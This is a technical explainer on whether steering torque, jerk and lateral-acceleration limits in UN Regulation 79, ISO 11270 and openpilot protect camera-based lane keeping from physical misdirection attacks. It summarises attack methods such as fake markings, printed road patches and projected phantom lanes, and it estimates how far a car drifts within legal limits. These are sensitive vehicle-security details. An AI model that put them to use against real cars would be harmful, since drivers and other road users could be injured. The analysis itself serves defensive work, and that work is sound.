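# Steering torque and lateral acceleration limits as a defence against attacks on lane keeping

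## How a false lane line becomes steering, and where limits act

Lane keeping is continuous automatic steering that holds a car in its lane. The term here includes lane centering, which keeps the car near the middle of the lane rather than only turning it back from the edge. Most systems on the market find the lane with a forward-facing camera. The industry classes them as Level 2 automation, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

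A misdirection attack changes the road surface or its markings so that a camera-based steering system detects a false lane and steers towards it. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists methods that researchers have tried, including faint extra markings, printed patches, shadows cast by blocking sunlight, and phantom lanes projected by a drone or digital billboard.

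Steering limits, however, act between the camera and the front wheels. They are bounds on the steering command or its effect that apply regardless of the camera's output. Regulators set some of these limits, carmakers build others into the power steering, and independent developers add their own. Most come from safety engineering and are meant to guard against faults rather than attacks, but they also restrict the steering that a false lane line can cause. Whether they amount to a defence depends on how far a car can still move within them before the driver intervenes.

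### From the camera to the tyres

Most carmakers don't publish their lane-keeping software, but openpilot is an open-source driver assistance system that owners add to their cars with hardware from the company comma.ai. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, report that it supports more than 300 car models and has over 10,000 users. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe how an older version processed a camera frame, and they consider its design typical.

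Twenty times a second, a neural network takes in an image of 512 by 256 pixels and outputs three lines: the left edge of the lane, the right edge and a predicted driving path. Each line consists of 192 points one metre apart, with an uncertainty score for each point. Because real lane lines barely change in a twentieth of a second, the network also carries over some information from the previous frame. A false marking causes errors at this stage by bending the output lines, which every later component then processes correctly as if they matched the road.

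The software then fits a smooth curve to each line and averages the predicted path with the midline of the lane, giving more weight to lines with better scores. A steering controller uses this path, the car's speed and the current steering angle to calculate the angle that would follow the path most closely. A designer can set a first limit here by capping the angles, or changes of angle, that the controller can plan.

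The next step turns the desired angle into commands for the car, one every 10 milliseconds. In the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, openpilot let each command change the steering angle by at most 0.25°. Suppose that a false lane in a single frame is so extreme that the desired angle becomes 90°. Only five commands go out before the next frame arrives, so the steering turns by at most 1.25°, and at 45 mph (72 km/h) the car shifts sideways by no more than 0.3 mm. If the next frame shows the true lane, a passenger feels nothing. The limit therefore makes an attack harder to build even if no driver intervenes, because the attacker has to produce a false lane in frame after frame while the car's own drift changes the view in each.

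From there the commands pass through the panda, a comma.ai device between openpilot and the car's network, which blocks commands that break its safety rules. The panda is a separate processor with its own code, so its rules still apply when openpilot has a fault. In a misdirection attack, openpilot is working as designed and has already limited its commands, so the panda should have little to block.

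The last stage is the electric power steering (EPS), the motor and controller that add torque to the steering and carry out lane-keeping commands. The EPS accepts a special class of messages for driver assistance, which are subject to the carmaker's own limits. comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* attributes much of openpilot's protection to these built-in limits. Tyre friction sets a final limit, but a car on dry asphalt can corner far harder than lane keeping ever requires, so friction does not protect against a false lane line.

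Each of these stages takes time. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* describe a program that learns how long each car takes to reach the lateral acceleration that openpilot has commanded. This delay slightly postpones the start of a false turn, but it also postpones the system's own correction once the true lane comes back into view.

Newer versions of openpilot have merged the early stages. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai has shipped models trained end to end, without reference to lane lines, since 2021. Such a model produces a driving path from the image without first identifying a lane, so an attacker has to bend the path directly. Chen and colleagues, who worked with version 0.9.7, represented an attack as a 3% error in the desired curvature, the reciprocal of the turning radius. They wrote this error into the network's output instead of printing a patch,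 so their experiment tested the stages after perception, not how easily a marking on the road could fool the newer model.

An attack that bends the detected lane line may not move the car out of its lane, so studies that measure only detection errors don't necessarily show a danger to the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70% of the time still failed to affect a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

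### Why a limit needs no view of the road

By the time a steering command reaches the panda or the EPS, it is a number. A genuine bend and a painted one can produce the same number, and the check compares it with a bound without any reference to the image. A cleverer patch therefore gains nothing against the check itself. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* makes a virtue of this: none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, so owners may experiment with the driving model as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. (Functional safety is the engineers' term for protection against malfunctions.)

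Lane keeping must be able to follow real bends, so the limits have to allow the steering those bends need. A false lane line that requires no more steering than a real bend will therefore pass the check. On a straight road, a gentle false curve to the left is enough to put the car into the next lane, and the check cannot detect that the road is straight. It can stop a violent swerve, but a moderate wrong turn requires another safeguard, which in a Level 2 system is mainly the driver.

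### Kinds of limit

Engineers bound several different quantities, and people often speak of them as if they were interchangeable. They are not, as the last column shows.

| Limit on | Usual unit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Nm | How hard the motor turns the steering | The resulting angle, which also depends on the tyres, the road and the driver's hands |
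| Steering angle | degrees | How far the steering turns | Lateral acceleration, which rises steeply with speed |
| Rate of change | Nm/s or degrees/s | How fast torque or angle builds up | The level that it finally reaches |
| Lateral acceleration | m/s² | How tightly the car may curve at its present speed | How abruptly the curve begins |
| Lateral jerk | m/s³ | How abruptly lateral acceleration builds up | The level that it finally reaches |

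Steering torque is the turning force on the steering column or rack. Lateral acceleration is acceleration at right angles to the direction of travel, and for a car on a steady curve it follows from the speed v and the radius R of the curve:

a = v²/R

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a curve with a radius of 300 m has a lateral acceleration of 900/300 = 3 m/s², or about 0.3 g. At half that speed on the same curve, the lateral acceleration is a quarter as large, 0.75 m/s². A fixed limit on steering angle is therefore a poor safeguard. The angle a car needs for a street corner would be dangerous on a motorway, so an angle limit has to shrink as speed rises, whereas a limit on lateral acceleration already accounts for speed.

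Lateral jerk is the rate at which lateral acceleration changes. If the car in the example takes one second to build up its 3 m/s², the average jerk is 3 m/s³. Some sources give jerk in multiples of gravity per second. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* attributes a value of 0.5 g/s, or about 4.9 m/s³, to UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment. Jerk matters to a supervising driver because the lower it is, the more of the first second the car spends turning gently. At constant speed, limiting how fast the steering angle can change in effect limits jerk.

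In a bend, the tyres push the steering back towards straight ahead with a torque that grows roughly in proportion to lateral acceleration. A cap on motor torque therefore also limits lateral acceleration, but only approximately, because a sloping road surface, friction in the steering and a hand on the wheel all change how much lateral acceleration a given motor torque produces.

Which limit a developer can apply depends partly on what the car accepts as a command. Some cars take a torque, others an angle or a curvature. *Program Listing for File dispatch.hpp*, from the documentation of the robotics software framework ROS, shows an electronic steering interface that accepts any of these, as well as a yaw rate, which is how fast the car's heading changes. A label next to the command determines how the car reads the number. Torque is given in steps of about 0.008 Nm and angle in steps of 0.1°.

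A torque command sets how hard the motor pushes, and the steering settles where that force balances the others, including the driver's grip. A check can read the force from the command but has to infer the path. With an angle command, the EPS applies whatever torque it needs, up to its own limits, to reach the angle. A check can then estimate the path from the angle and the speed, but the command no longer determines how hard the wheel will resist the driver. The estimate is simplest for a curvature command, because lateral acceleration is curvature times speed squared.

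The ROS interface also has a field for the maximum speed of the steering movement, and a value of 255 in that field means no limit. Because the sender of the command can switch this limit off, it doesn't count as protection. A protective limit has to be enforced where the sender cannot change it.

None of the limits in the table restricts how long a car may steer the wrong way. Even at a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², a car will leave any lane if the wrong steering lasts long enough.

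### Lane margin and recoverable drift

How long is long enough depends on the room available. Lane margin is the distance from the side of a centred car to the lane line:

lane margin = (lane width − car width)/2

Sato and colleagues calculated the margin between car and lane line for a Toyota RAV4, including its mirrors, on roads of standard US width. The margin is 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road, consistent with a car 2.13 m wide centred in lanes of 3.6 m and 2.7 m. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a shorter preliminary paper, used 0.745 m for the highway. That difference is trivial compared with the difference between the two kinds of road.

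Even these figures assume that the car starts in the middle of the lane. In simulated highway driving without any attack, Chen and colleagues recorded how close openpilot came to a lane line in six traffic scenarios. The smallest distance was between 0.44 m and 0.63 m in five scenarios and 0.07 m in the sixth. A simulator may exaggerate such wandering, but much of the margin may already be gone if an attack begins on a bend.

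A drift is recoverable if the driver can notice and correct it before the car crosses the lane line. A weaker definition requires only that the car hits nothing. On a highway with an empty hard shoulder, a car can cross the line by a metre or more and return unharmed, which meets only the weaker definition. The two definitions are nearly the same on a narrow road with a lorry approaching in the opposite lane. Safety in the weaker sense therefore depends on the car's surroundings, which a steering limit does not change and an attacker can choose.

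In either sense, the outcome depends on takeover time, the time from the start of wrong steering to the driver's first effective correction. Drivers must begin correcting some distance before the line, because they first have to stop the car's sideways motion. A limit must therefore slow the drift enough for the driver to correct in time. If a limit lengthens a departure from half a second to one second, but drivers need two, the car still leaves the lane.

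The designers of openpilot rely on both limits and an attentive driver. On its *Safety* documentation page, comma.ai describes driver alertness as necessary but not sufficient, and also requires that the car not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. The attack researchers argue that the car leaves its lane before the driver can act. Sato and colleagues report that their dirty road patch, a printed sheet disguised as a road repair, caused the car to leave its lane in under 0.91 seconds on average, while they allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react.

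The two camps disagree less about the car's motion than one might expect. According to *Safety*, the standards that openpilot follows permit a deviation of 1 m after 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation, by which time a centred RAV4 on a highway would be over the lane line. Strictly, then, the designers' position can hold only if an attentive driver corrects the steering in well under a second, or if the limits on a real car are tighter than the standards require.

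## What UN Regulation 79 and related rules allow

Countries that apply UN Regulation 79 require type approval, which means a carmaker must show an approval authority that a new model complies before selling it. The regulation's rules for lane keeping come from amendments made in 2017, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

The requirements described here come from the November 2018 consolidated text of *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes these rules. The forum has amended the text many times since, including changes that took effect on 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs summarises most of these amendments, and none of its summaries mentions a new ceiling on lateral acceleration. A European Union document on EUR-Lex lists Regulation 79 among the rules the forum might amend again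 in March 2026.

### The limits for Category B1

Regulation 79's term for automatic steering assistance is "automatically commanded steering function", or ACSF. ACSF Category B1 covers steering that helps the driver keep the car in its chosen lane. For each speed band, the carmaker declares the maximum lateral acceleration up to which its system will work. For cars and vans, the declared value must lie within these bounds:

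| Speed (km/h) | Lowest value the carmaker may declare | Highest value the carmaker may declare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 60 | 0 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Over 60 to 100 | 0.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Over 100 to 130 | 0.8 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Over 130 | 0.3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

Manufacturers of buses and lorries may declare a maximum lateral acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s² at any speed. The lowest value they may declare is 0 at speeds up to 30 km/h, 0.3 m/s² above 30 and up to 60 km/h, and 0.5 m/s² above 60 km/h.

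The upper bound protects people from the system, and the lower bound ensures that the system is useful. When a bend requires less lateral acceleration than the declared value, the system must keep the car from crossing a lane marking. The system may exceed the declared value by up to 0.3 m/s², but never the upper bound. A car with a declared value of 1 m/s² may therefore reach 1.3 m/s², but a car declared at 3 m/s², the upper bound, may not exceed that value.

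The regulation lets carmakers choose from a wide range of lateral acceleration limits. At 120 km/h, a system limited to 0.8 m/s² can follow a curve with a radius of about 1,390 m, and one limited to 3 m/s² can follow a curve of about 370 m. A carmaker whose system only needs to handle gentle motorway bends could legally choose a limit near a quarter of the maximum, though the regulation does not require this. A false lane line could then turn the car much less sharply.

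The limit on lateral jerk is 5 m/s³, as a moving average over half a second, which amounts to

|a(t) − a(t − 0.5 s)| ≤ 5 m/s³ × 0.5 s = 2.5 m/s²

Lateral acceleration may therefore change by no more than 2.5 m/s² in any half-second. At a steady 5 m/s³, a car goes from driving straight to the full 3 m/s² in 0.6 seconds. Because the limit is an average over the half-second, the build-up can also be uneven, with most of the 2.5 m/s² arriving early, as long as the power steering can turn the wheels that fast. The jerk limit thus prevents a sudden wrench of the wheel but delays the full legal turn by little more than half a second.

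A third limit caps the force the driver needs to override the system at 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. On a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, that force produces a torque of 9.5 Nm. The driver must also be able to switch the system off at any time with a single action. Both rules make a correction physically easy, but they do not affect how soon the driver notices that one is needed.

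Under UN Regulation 79, the system must show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel and add a sound within 30 seconds. It must switch itself off no later than 30 seconds after the sound starts. When a false lane line appears, the driver may therefore have had both hands off the wheel for almost 15 seconds without any warning. The dirty road patch of Sato and colleagues took a car out of its lane in less than one second.

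### What happens at the limit

A real bend may require more lateral acceleration than the system can supply, and the car then drifts towards the outside of the bend. Under the 2018 text, if a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking and the driver is not steering, the system must keep assisting, even at its limit, and must warn the driver with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration.

An amendment in force since October 2022 qualifies this duty. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it clarifies that the system may be unable to continue its support under conditions the manufacturer sets out in its safety concept. An earlier draft from associations of carmakers and suppliers, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), gave the examples of a road without lane markings and a car that has drifted so far out of its lane that the system may no longer recognise the lane.

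The warning and the continued support do little to help in a misdirection attack. To give the warning, the system must detect a tyre crossing the lane marking, but a system following a false line may calculate that the car is centred while it crosses the real one. The car may also be well below its lateral acceleration limit. If the false lane requires only 1 m/s² and the carmaker has declared a maximum of 3 m/s², the system has not reached the limit that would trigger a warning.

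Regulation 79 sets stricter limits for other kinds of automatic steering. A Category C system, which changes lanes when the driver signals, may add no more than 1 m/s² to the lateral acceleration caused by the bend. A car changing lanes at its driver's request must therefore move over more gently than a car following a false line into the same lane. Lane keeping could not easily adopt the 1 m/s² limit as a defence, because the system would need to know how much the road really bends, and it gets that information from the camera.

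When emergency steering swerves the car to avoid a collision and one side of the lane has no marking, the regulation allows it to shift the car towards that side by at most 0.75 m. This is close to the lane margin of 0.735 m that Sato and colleagues calculated for a RAV4 on a highway. A distance limit addresses the danger of a misdirection attack much more directly than an acceleration limit, but Category B1 has no distance limit, and it is hard to see how it could have one. Unlike a swerve, which has a beginning and an end, lane keeping steers continuously, and on a winding road the car must move sideways by many metres just to stay in its lane.

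Corrective steering functions briefly turn a car back when it is about to leave its lane. They have the same 50 N limit on override force, but their provisions set no numerical limit on lateral acceleration or jerk, so the 3 m/s² ceiling applies to continuous lane keeping but not to them.

### How a car is tested

The Technical Service carries out the approval tests on flat, dry asphalt or concrete, at temperatures between 0 and 45 °C. The lane must be at least 3.5 m wide, with standard markings in good condition. Four tests apply to Category B1.

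In the lane-keeping test, the car drives at constant speed around a marked curve with nobody touching the steering wheel. The curve requires between 80 and 90 per cent of the declared maximum lateral acceleration. To pass, the car must stay between the markings and within the jerk limit.

In the maximum lateral acceleration test, the Technical Service picks a speed and a bend radius that would require a lateral acceleration more than 0.3 m/s² above the declared maximum, so more than 3.3 m/s² for a car declared at 3 m/s². The car passes if its lateral acceleration and jerk stay within the limits. It doesn't have to stay in the lane, and at constant speed it couldn't do so without exceeding the acceleration limit. This is the closest type approval comes to testing an attack, because the camera detects a lane that requires too much steering and the car must not follow it fully.

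The override test is less demanding than the 50 N limit suggests. The driver steers against the system on a curve that requires 80 to 90 per cent of the lowest value in the table, not of the carmaker's declared value. Between 60 and 100 km/h, that is 0.40 to 0.45 m/s², which is a barely noticeable bend. The carmaker must show in documents that the force stays below 50 N across the whole operating range. The assurance that a driver could override a false turn at 2 or 3 m/s² with less than 50 N therefore comes from these documents, not from the prescribed test.

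The last test checks the hands-off warnings. The driver lets go of the steering wheel and waits for the system to give its warnings and switch off, so the track must be long enough for at least 65 seconds of driving.

Testers measure lateral acceleration at the car's centre of gravity and exclude the effects of body movement. A body that leans outwards by 3° in a bend adds about 0.5 m/s² to the reading of a sensor fixed to it, because the sensor then picks up part of gravity. The raw signal also contains vibration. Jerk is especially sensitive to this because a small, rapid wobble in acceleration has a large rate of change. Engineers remove the vibration with a filter that suppresses frequencies above a chosen cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, the filter also flattens short peaks that the car itself produced.

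The 2018 text left much of the measurement method unspecified. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2020 amendment required at least 100 measurements per second and specified the filters and cut-off frequencies. It also allowed testers to measure the override force with the car's own sensor or an external device such as a steering robot. Results from before and after the change may differ slightly even for identical cars.

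### A required result without a required limiter

The wording of Regulation 79 only partly supports the claim that such limits apply whatever the camera detects. The carmaker must design the system so that "excessive intervention of steering control is suppressed", and one stated purpose is to avoid unexpected vehicle behaviour. The rule has no exemption for camera errors, so a car that exceeded 3 m/s² because of a painted line would break it just as it would on a real bend.

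The regulation prescribes the result and leaves the means to the carmaker. The limit could sit in the power steering, in a separate monitoring computer or in the same software that interprets the camera image, and only the first two are independent of that software. A hypothetical system might calculate lateral acceleration from the curvature of the detected lane and not follow any lane that curves too tightly. If a false line on a straight road then made the lane appear to jump one metre to the left, the detected curvature would still be zero, so the lane would pass the check even as the controller steered hard towards the false centre. A check on the final steering command would catch this. Track tests might never reveal the difference between the two checks, because their markings are genuine and continuous.

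Annex 6, on electronic control systems, comes closer to requiring independence. The manufacturer's documents must show that the system respects the performance requirements "under non-fault and fault conditions" and doesn't create safety-critical risks in either. Since the ceiling on lateral acceleration is such a requirement, it still applies when a processor crashes or a message is corrupted. The manufacturer must analyse how the system reacts to any individual fault that affects the control of the vehicle. Acceptable reactions include falling back to part of the system, switching to a backup and removing the assistance, with a warning to the driver.

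The Technical Service then audits this analysis and simulates a failure in at least one unit by feeding in the signals the faulty unit would produce. It does not test several failures at once. A single faulty unit must not defeat the safety concept, so engineers have a good reason to keep the limiter separate from the camera software. Outsiders can't easily check whether a manufacturer has done this, because manufacturers discuss the technical files with the authorities in confidence.

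A misdirection attack, however, involves no faulty unit. Annex 6 also mentions hazards, and a Technical Service is free to examine a misleading marking as one of them. But the annex does not include deceptive paint among its examples of environmental conditions, which are climate, temperature, dust, water and ice.

The drafters did consider outsiders taking control of the steering, but through external signals. The introduction to Regulation 79 rules out general approval for systems that obey such signals, including transmissions from roadside beacons or active devices embedded in the road. It permits systems that use "passive infrastructure features", such as lane markings. A printed patch that steers the car is also passive, because it transmits nothing. The regulation requires protection against unauthorised operation for remote-controlled parking, but the Category B1 provisions have no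 such clause.

The lateral acceleration limit applies by law regardless of the camera's output, but its implementation may or may not depend on the camera. The maximum lateral acceleration test and Annex 6 together give fair grounds for expecting the limit to hold during a violent false turn. The limit does not prevent a false turn below 3 m/s², because the car is allowed to make it.

### The dispute over the ceiling

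Between 2019 and 2021, AVERE, the European association for electric mobility, argued for a higher ceiling in GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. In September 2019, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), AVERE presented videos, simulations and fleet data, and referred to a driving demonstration that Tesla had organised. Two months later AVERE proposed a ceiling of up to 4 m/s² for cars and vans at speeds up to 80 km/h, provided that there was no heavy rain and the air temperature was above 4 °C.

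The proposal seems to respond to cases in which the limit itself makes a car leave its lane, even though the camera has detected the lane correctly. A car that enters a bend with a radius of 100 m at 60 km/h needs a lateral acceleration of 2.8 m/s², which is within the limit of 3 m/s². If the bend then tightens to 70 m, as some motorway exits do, the car needs almost 4 m/s². Unless the driver intervenes or the car brakes, it drifts outwards by about half a metre in the first second and crosses the lane line soon afterwards.

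GRVA could not agree on the change. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway expressed concerns in February 2020, while the European Commission, South Korea, the United Kingdom and OICA, the carmakers' international organisation, supported it. The Dutch expert argued that the problems came from the manufacturer's design choices, not from the regulation. The session report doesn't specify these choices, but speed may have been one of them. In the example above, a car that slowed from 60 to 52 km/h before the tight part could follow the bend without exceeding 3 m/s². AVERE's first proposal, from July 2019, would have allowed cars to change speed in the test bends, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019).

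AVERE made a narrower request in November 2020, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) describes as a "grace time". It would have let the system exceed 3 m/s² by up to 40 per cent for up to two seconds when the radius of a bend changed unexpectedly. The resulting limit of 4.2 m/s² would have been enough to take a given bend about 18 per cent faster. France, the European Commission and the United Kingdom were in favour. The Netherlands objected that the change could lead to overreliance and to mode confusion, in which drivers misjudge what the system is doing. Germany suggested a task force, GRVA put the proposal on hold, and AVERE withdrew it in the autumn of 2021.

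Both sides had a point about safety. Bends that tighten are a common hazard, and a car that runs wide without warning can surprise even a careful driver. But when a system handles almost every bend, drivers come to expect it to handle the next one, and two extra seconds of steering don't help if the bend lasts four seconds.

The objections that GlobalAutoRegs records concern drivers and car design and don't mention attacks, but the grace time would have mattered for attacks too. A false curve on a straight road looks to the camera like an unexpected change of radius. If the system relied on the camera to decide when to allow the extra 40 per cent, an attacker could have used paint to trigger it for two seconds, more than twice the time that the dirty road patch needed. The dispute also shows why regulators can't simply lower the ceiling to stop misdirection. At 2 m/s², the car in the example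 could not follow even the 100 m bend at 60 km/h, and its driver would have to help far more often.

### ISO 11270 and UN Regulation 171

ISO 11270 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for lane keeping assistance. According to a summary of the standard, it sets the same limits as Regulation 79, with a maximum lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and a maximum jerk of 5 m/s³. The basic speed range is 20 to 30 m/s (72 to 108 km/h), although manufacturers may extend it. The driver must be able to override the system, and the steering must fade out smoothly when the system goes from active to standby. Unlike Regulation 79, the standard is binding only if a law or contract refers to it, so developers such as comma.ai follow it by choice.

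ISO is drafting a replacement standard. It describes the draft as covering safety systems that support manual driving by preventing departures from the lane or road. The draft expressly excludes systems that reduce the driver's steering work through sustained lateral control. Lane centering like openpilot's is sustained lateral control, so the new standard would not cover it even if the two numbers stayed the same.

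The newer UN rule for such products is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which give sustained help with both steering and speed. According to its introduction, drivers remain responsible at all times and must permanently monitor the surroundings and the system. UNECE has since amended Regulation 79 to separate the scope of the two regulations. A system approved under Regulation 171 must meet that regulation's requirements, and the Category B1 figures may not apply to it.

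The recent amendments to Regulation 171 are mostly about the driver's role. In 2026 GRVA adopted a draft new series of amendments and sent it to a vote scheduled for June. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but was concerned that allowing more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the system might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A separate proposal from April, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists as under formal review, would let systems operate without asking drivers to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

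These changes can make misdirection harder to recover from even if the steering limits stay the same. A driver whose hands are in their lap has to reach for the wheel before correcting anything, so the same lateral acceleration is harder to counter. Better monitoring of the driver's eyes may make up for some of that delay by keeping attention on the road, but it can't remove the time it takes to reach the wheel.

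### Where the rules apply

According to GlobalAutoRegs, 48 contracting parties applied Regulation 79 in June 2023. They don't all have to use the same version, and some countries refer to it in their own rules. For example, *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018), from the Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities, accepts compliance with Regulation 79 up to the 02 series of amendments, which introduced Category B1, and reprints the UN text in an appendix.

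The United States does not apply the UN regulations. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval. Regulation 79's ceiling of 3 m/s² therefore has no legal force there, whether or not a federal standard sets a similar limit. A manufacturer may well use the same steering software in both markets, but European approval does not prove that the American version of a car has the same limits.

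## Torque limits inside the car's power steering

Regulation 79's lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² applies only to cars subject to the regulation. In many cars, wherever they are sold, the EPS also accepts only a modest torque from lane keeping, mainly so that the driver can overpower the system. This torque limit also restricts how sharply a false lane line can turn the car, though much less precisely than a limit on lateral acceleration.

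### How the motor adds torque

When a driver turns the steering wheel, a bar in the steering column twists slightly. A sensor measures the twist to find the driver's torque, and a control module uses that torque and the car's speed to calculate how much torque a motor should add. The motor acts either on the column or on the rack, the toothed bar that moves the front wheels. As Becker, Brewer and colleagues explain in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, the column permanently connects the driver to the front wheels, so the driver can still steer if the motor stops adding torque.

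Lane keeping uses the same motor. The EPS receives a torque request and weighs it against the driver's steering and any requests from other systems, such as stability control. It can then turn the wheels without anyone touching the steering wheel.

The motor can overpower a driver because carmakers choose one strong enough for parking. Suppose turning the front wheels of a stationary car takes 40 Nm at the steering wheel, and the designers want the driver to supply only 4 Nm. The motor has to supply the other 36 Nm. If it applied that torque against the driver, the driver would have to pull with about 190 N to hold a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, nearly four times the override force that Regulation 79 allows. A stronger motor can apply more torque than a person can resist.

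At higher speeds the tyres roll as they turn instead of scrubbing against the road, so steering needs far less torque. Designers therefore reduce the motor's help as speed rises, and they usually consider speed when limiting driver assistance too.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) gives ±3 Nm as an example of a torque limit for lane centering. If that torque acts at the steering wheel in the example above, it is a twelfth of what the motor can supply, and the driver can hold the wheel against it with about 16 N at the rim. The paper names no make of car and reports no measurement, so the figure is only a rough guide to the limit in any particular car.

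When the driver's hands are off the wheel, only friction and the resistance of the tyres oppose a torque of 3 Nm, so it can still steer a car out of its lane.

This protection depends on the EPS receiving accurate vehicle data through its intended interface. A road marking cannot alter that data, but an intruder on the car's network might.

### How NHTSA's analysts rated the hazards

Becker and colleagues did their lane-centering study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They followed ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, and analysed a generic system instead of one carmaker's product. They considered how each of 24 functions might go wrong, for example by doing too much, doing too little or acting in the wrong direction. They identified 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. One of the 24 functions calculates the torque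 limit, and all seven malfunctions they identified for it were hazardous, so engineers also have to guard against the limiter failing.

The analysts grouped the results into five hazards:

- too little steering to stay in the lane
- too much steering, which takes the car out of it
- an unexpected shutdown
- a poor handover between driver and system
- interference with other vehicle systems

ISO 26262 rates a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Together they determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous engineering. For the highest severity, S3, the levels are:

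| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means that the hazard does not reach level A. A hazard takes the highest level it reaches in any driving situation the analysts considered. One of their examples is excessive steering at 40 to 100 km/h on an undivided highway, which could cause a head-on collision. They rated it S3, and E4 because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions. They chose C3 because the example concerned a more automated car whose driver might not be ready to intervene.

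For Level 2 systems that keep the driver engaged, Becker and colleagues rated excessive steering D and the other four hazards B. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives a D, so they must have considered excessive steering difficult or impossible to control in at least one situation, even for an engaged driver. However, they assumed no limit on the system's torque when they defined the hazard, so the rating is good evidence that lane centering needs a limit but does not show whether drivers can control a car that has one.

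A torque limit can improve controllability, but it does not change severity or exposure, because a head-on collision is just as deadly and the road just as common. If a limit made the same event simply controllable, its level in the table would fall from D to B. Experiments with drivers, which the study did not include, would be needed to determine whether 3 Nm or any other value achieves this.

The analysts also rated Level 2 systems that allow the driver's attention to wander, and gave all five hazards a D for these systems. They justified the distinction by citing one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. A car following a false lane line may give no warning, so even 0.7 seconds could be too low an estimate for a driver who isn't looking.

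### Which limits the study proposes

Two of the proposed requirements restrict the torque itself. The system must not interfere significantly with a driver who is taking over, and its torque must suit the current use. The second would allow more torque on a slow, winding road than on a motorway, for example. Neither sets a limit in newton metres.

Another requirement is that the system should enter a safe state and notify the driver when the calculated torque exceeds the limit. Safe states include restricting the system's operation and, if the driver is engaged, switching it off immediately. A simpler limiter would reduce the command to the maximum and keep steering. If an attack creates a false lane and following it would require more torque than the limit allows, the simpler limiter follows it as far as it can, whereas the proposed system stops operating normally and alerts the driver.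 A false lane that requires less torque than the limit triggers neither response.

The analysts proposed additional requirements, including a limit on lateral acceleration, but left its value "TBD". They also wanted the system to detect perception failures, including those caused by "ghost markings", skid marks and debris. This requirement comes closest to a defence against misdirection, but they did not specify how to meet it.

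These requirements illustrate the method and are not NHTSA's official position. At the time of the study, no federal safety standard covered lane centering.

Neither NHTSA's lane-centering study nor its work on steering systems covers a misdirection attack, in which the EPS exactly carries out a command based on a false lane. The lane-centering study excludes perception failures from its hazard analysis unless faulty electronics cause them. The work on steering systems covers cars that move sideways more or faster than the driver or another vehicle system has commanded, or in the opposite direction.

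In one proposed test of lane centering, engineers would swap the sensor's signals for the left and right lane markings while the car follows its lane, then check whether the system detects the fault and either stays in the lane or enters a safe state. A false marking would be harder to detect than this swap because the signals it produces can be consistent with each other.

### Why a torque limit is not an acceleration limit

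In a steady bend, the front tyres push the front of the car sideways with a force of m × a, where m is the mass that the front wheels carry and a is the lateral acceleration. The force acts a small distance d behind the axis around which the wheels steer, so it tries to straighten them with a torque of m × a × d. The steering gear divides this torque by the steering ratio i, the number of degrees that the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. A torque T at the steering wheel can therefore hold a lateral acceleration of roughly

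a = T × i/(m × d)

With 900 kg on the front wheels, a distance of 5 cm and a steering ratio of 15, a torque of 3 Nm holds a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s². With 1,200 kg on the front wheels, the same torque holds only 0.75 m/s². If different tyres reduce the distance to 4 cm, the original car reaches 1.25 m/s². These values are illustrative. The formula ignores friction and assumes that the EPS applies the requested torque without amplifying it. If the EPS amplified the request, as it does the driver's own torque, the car would turn harder.

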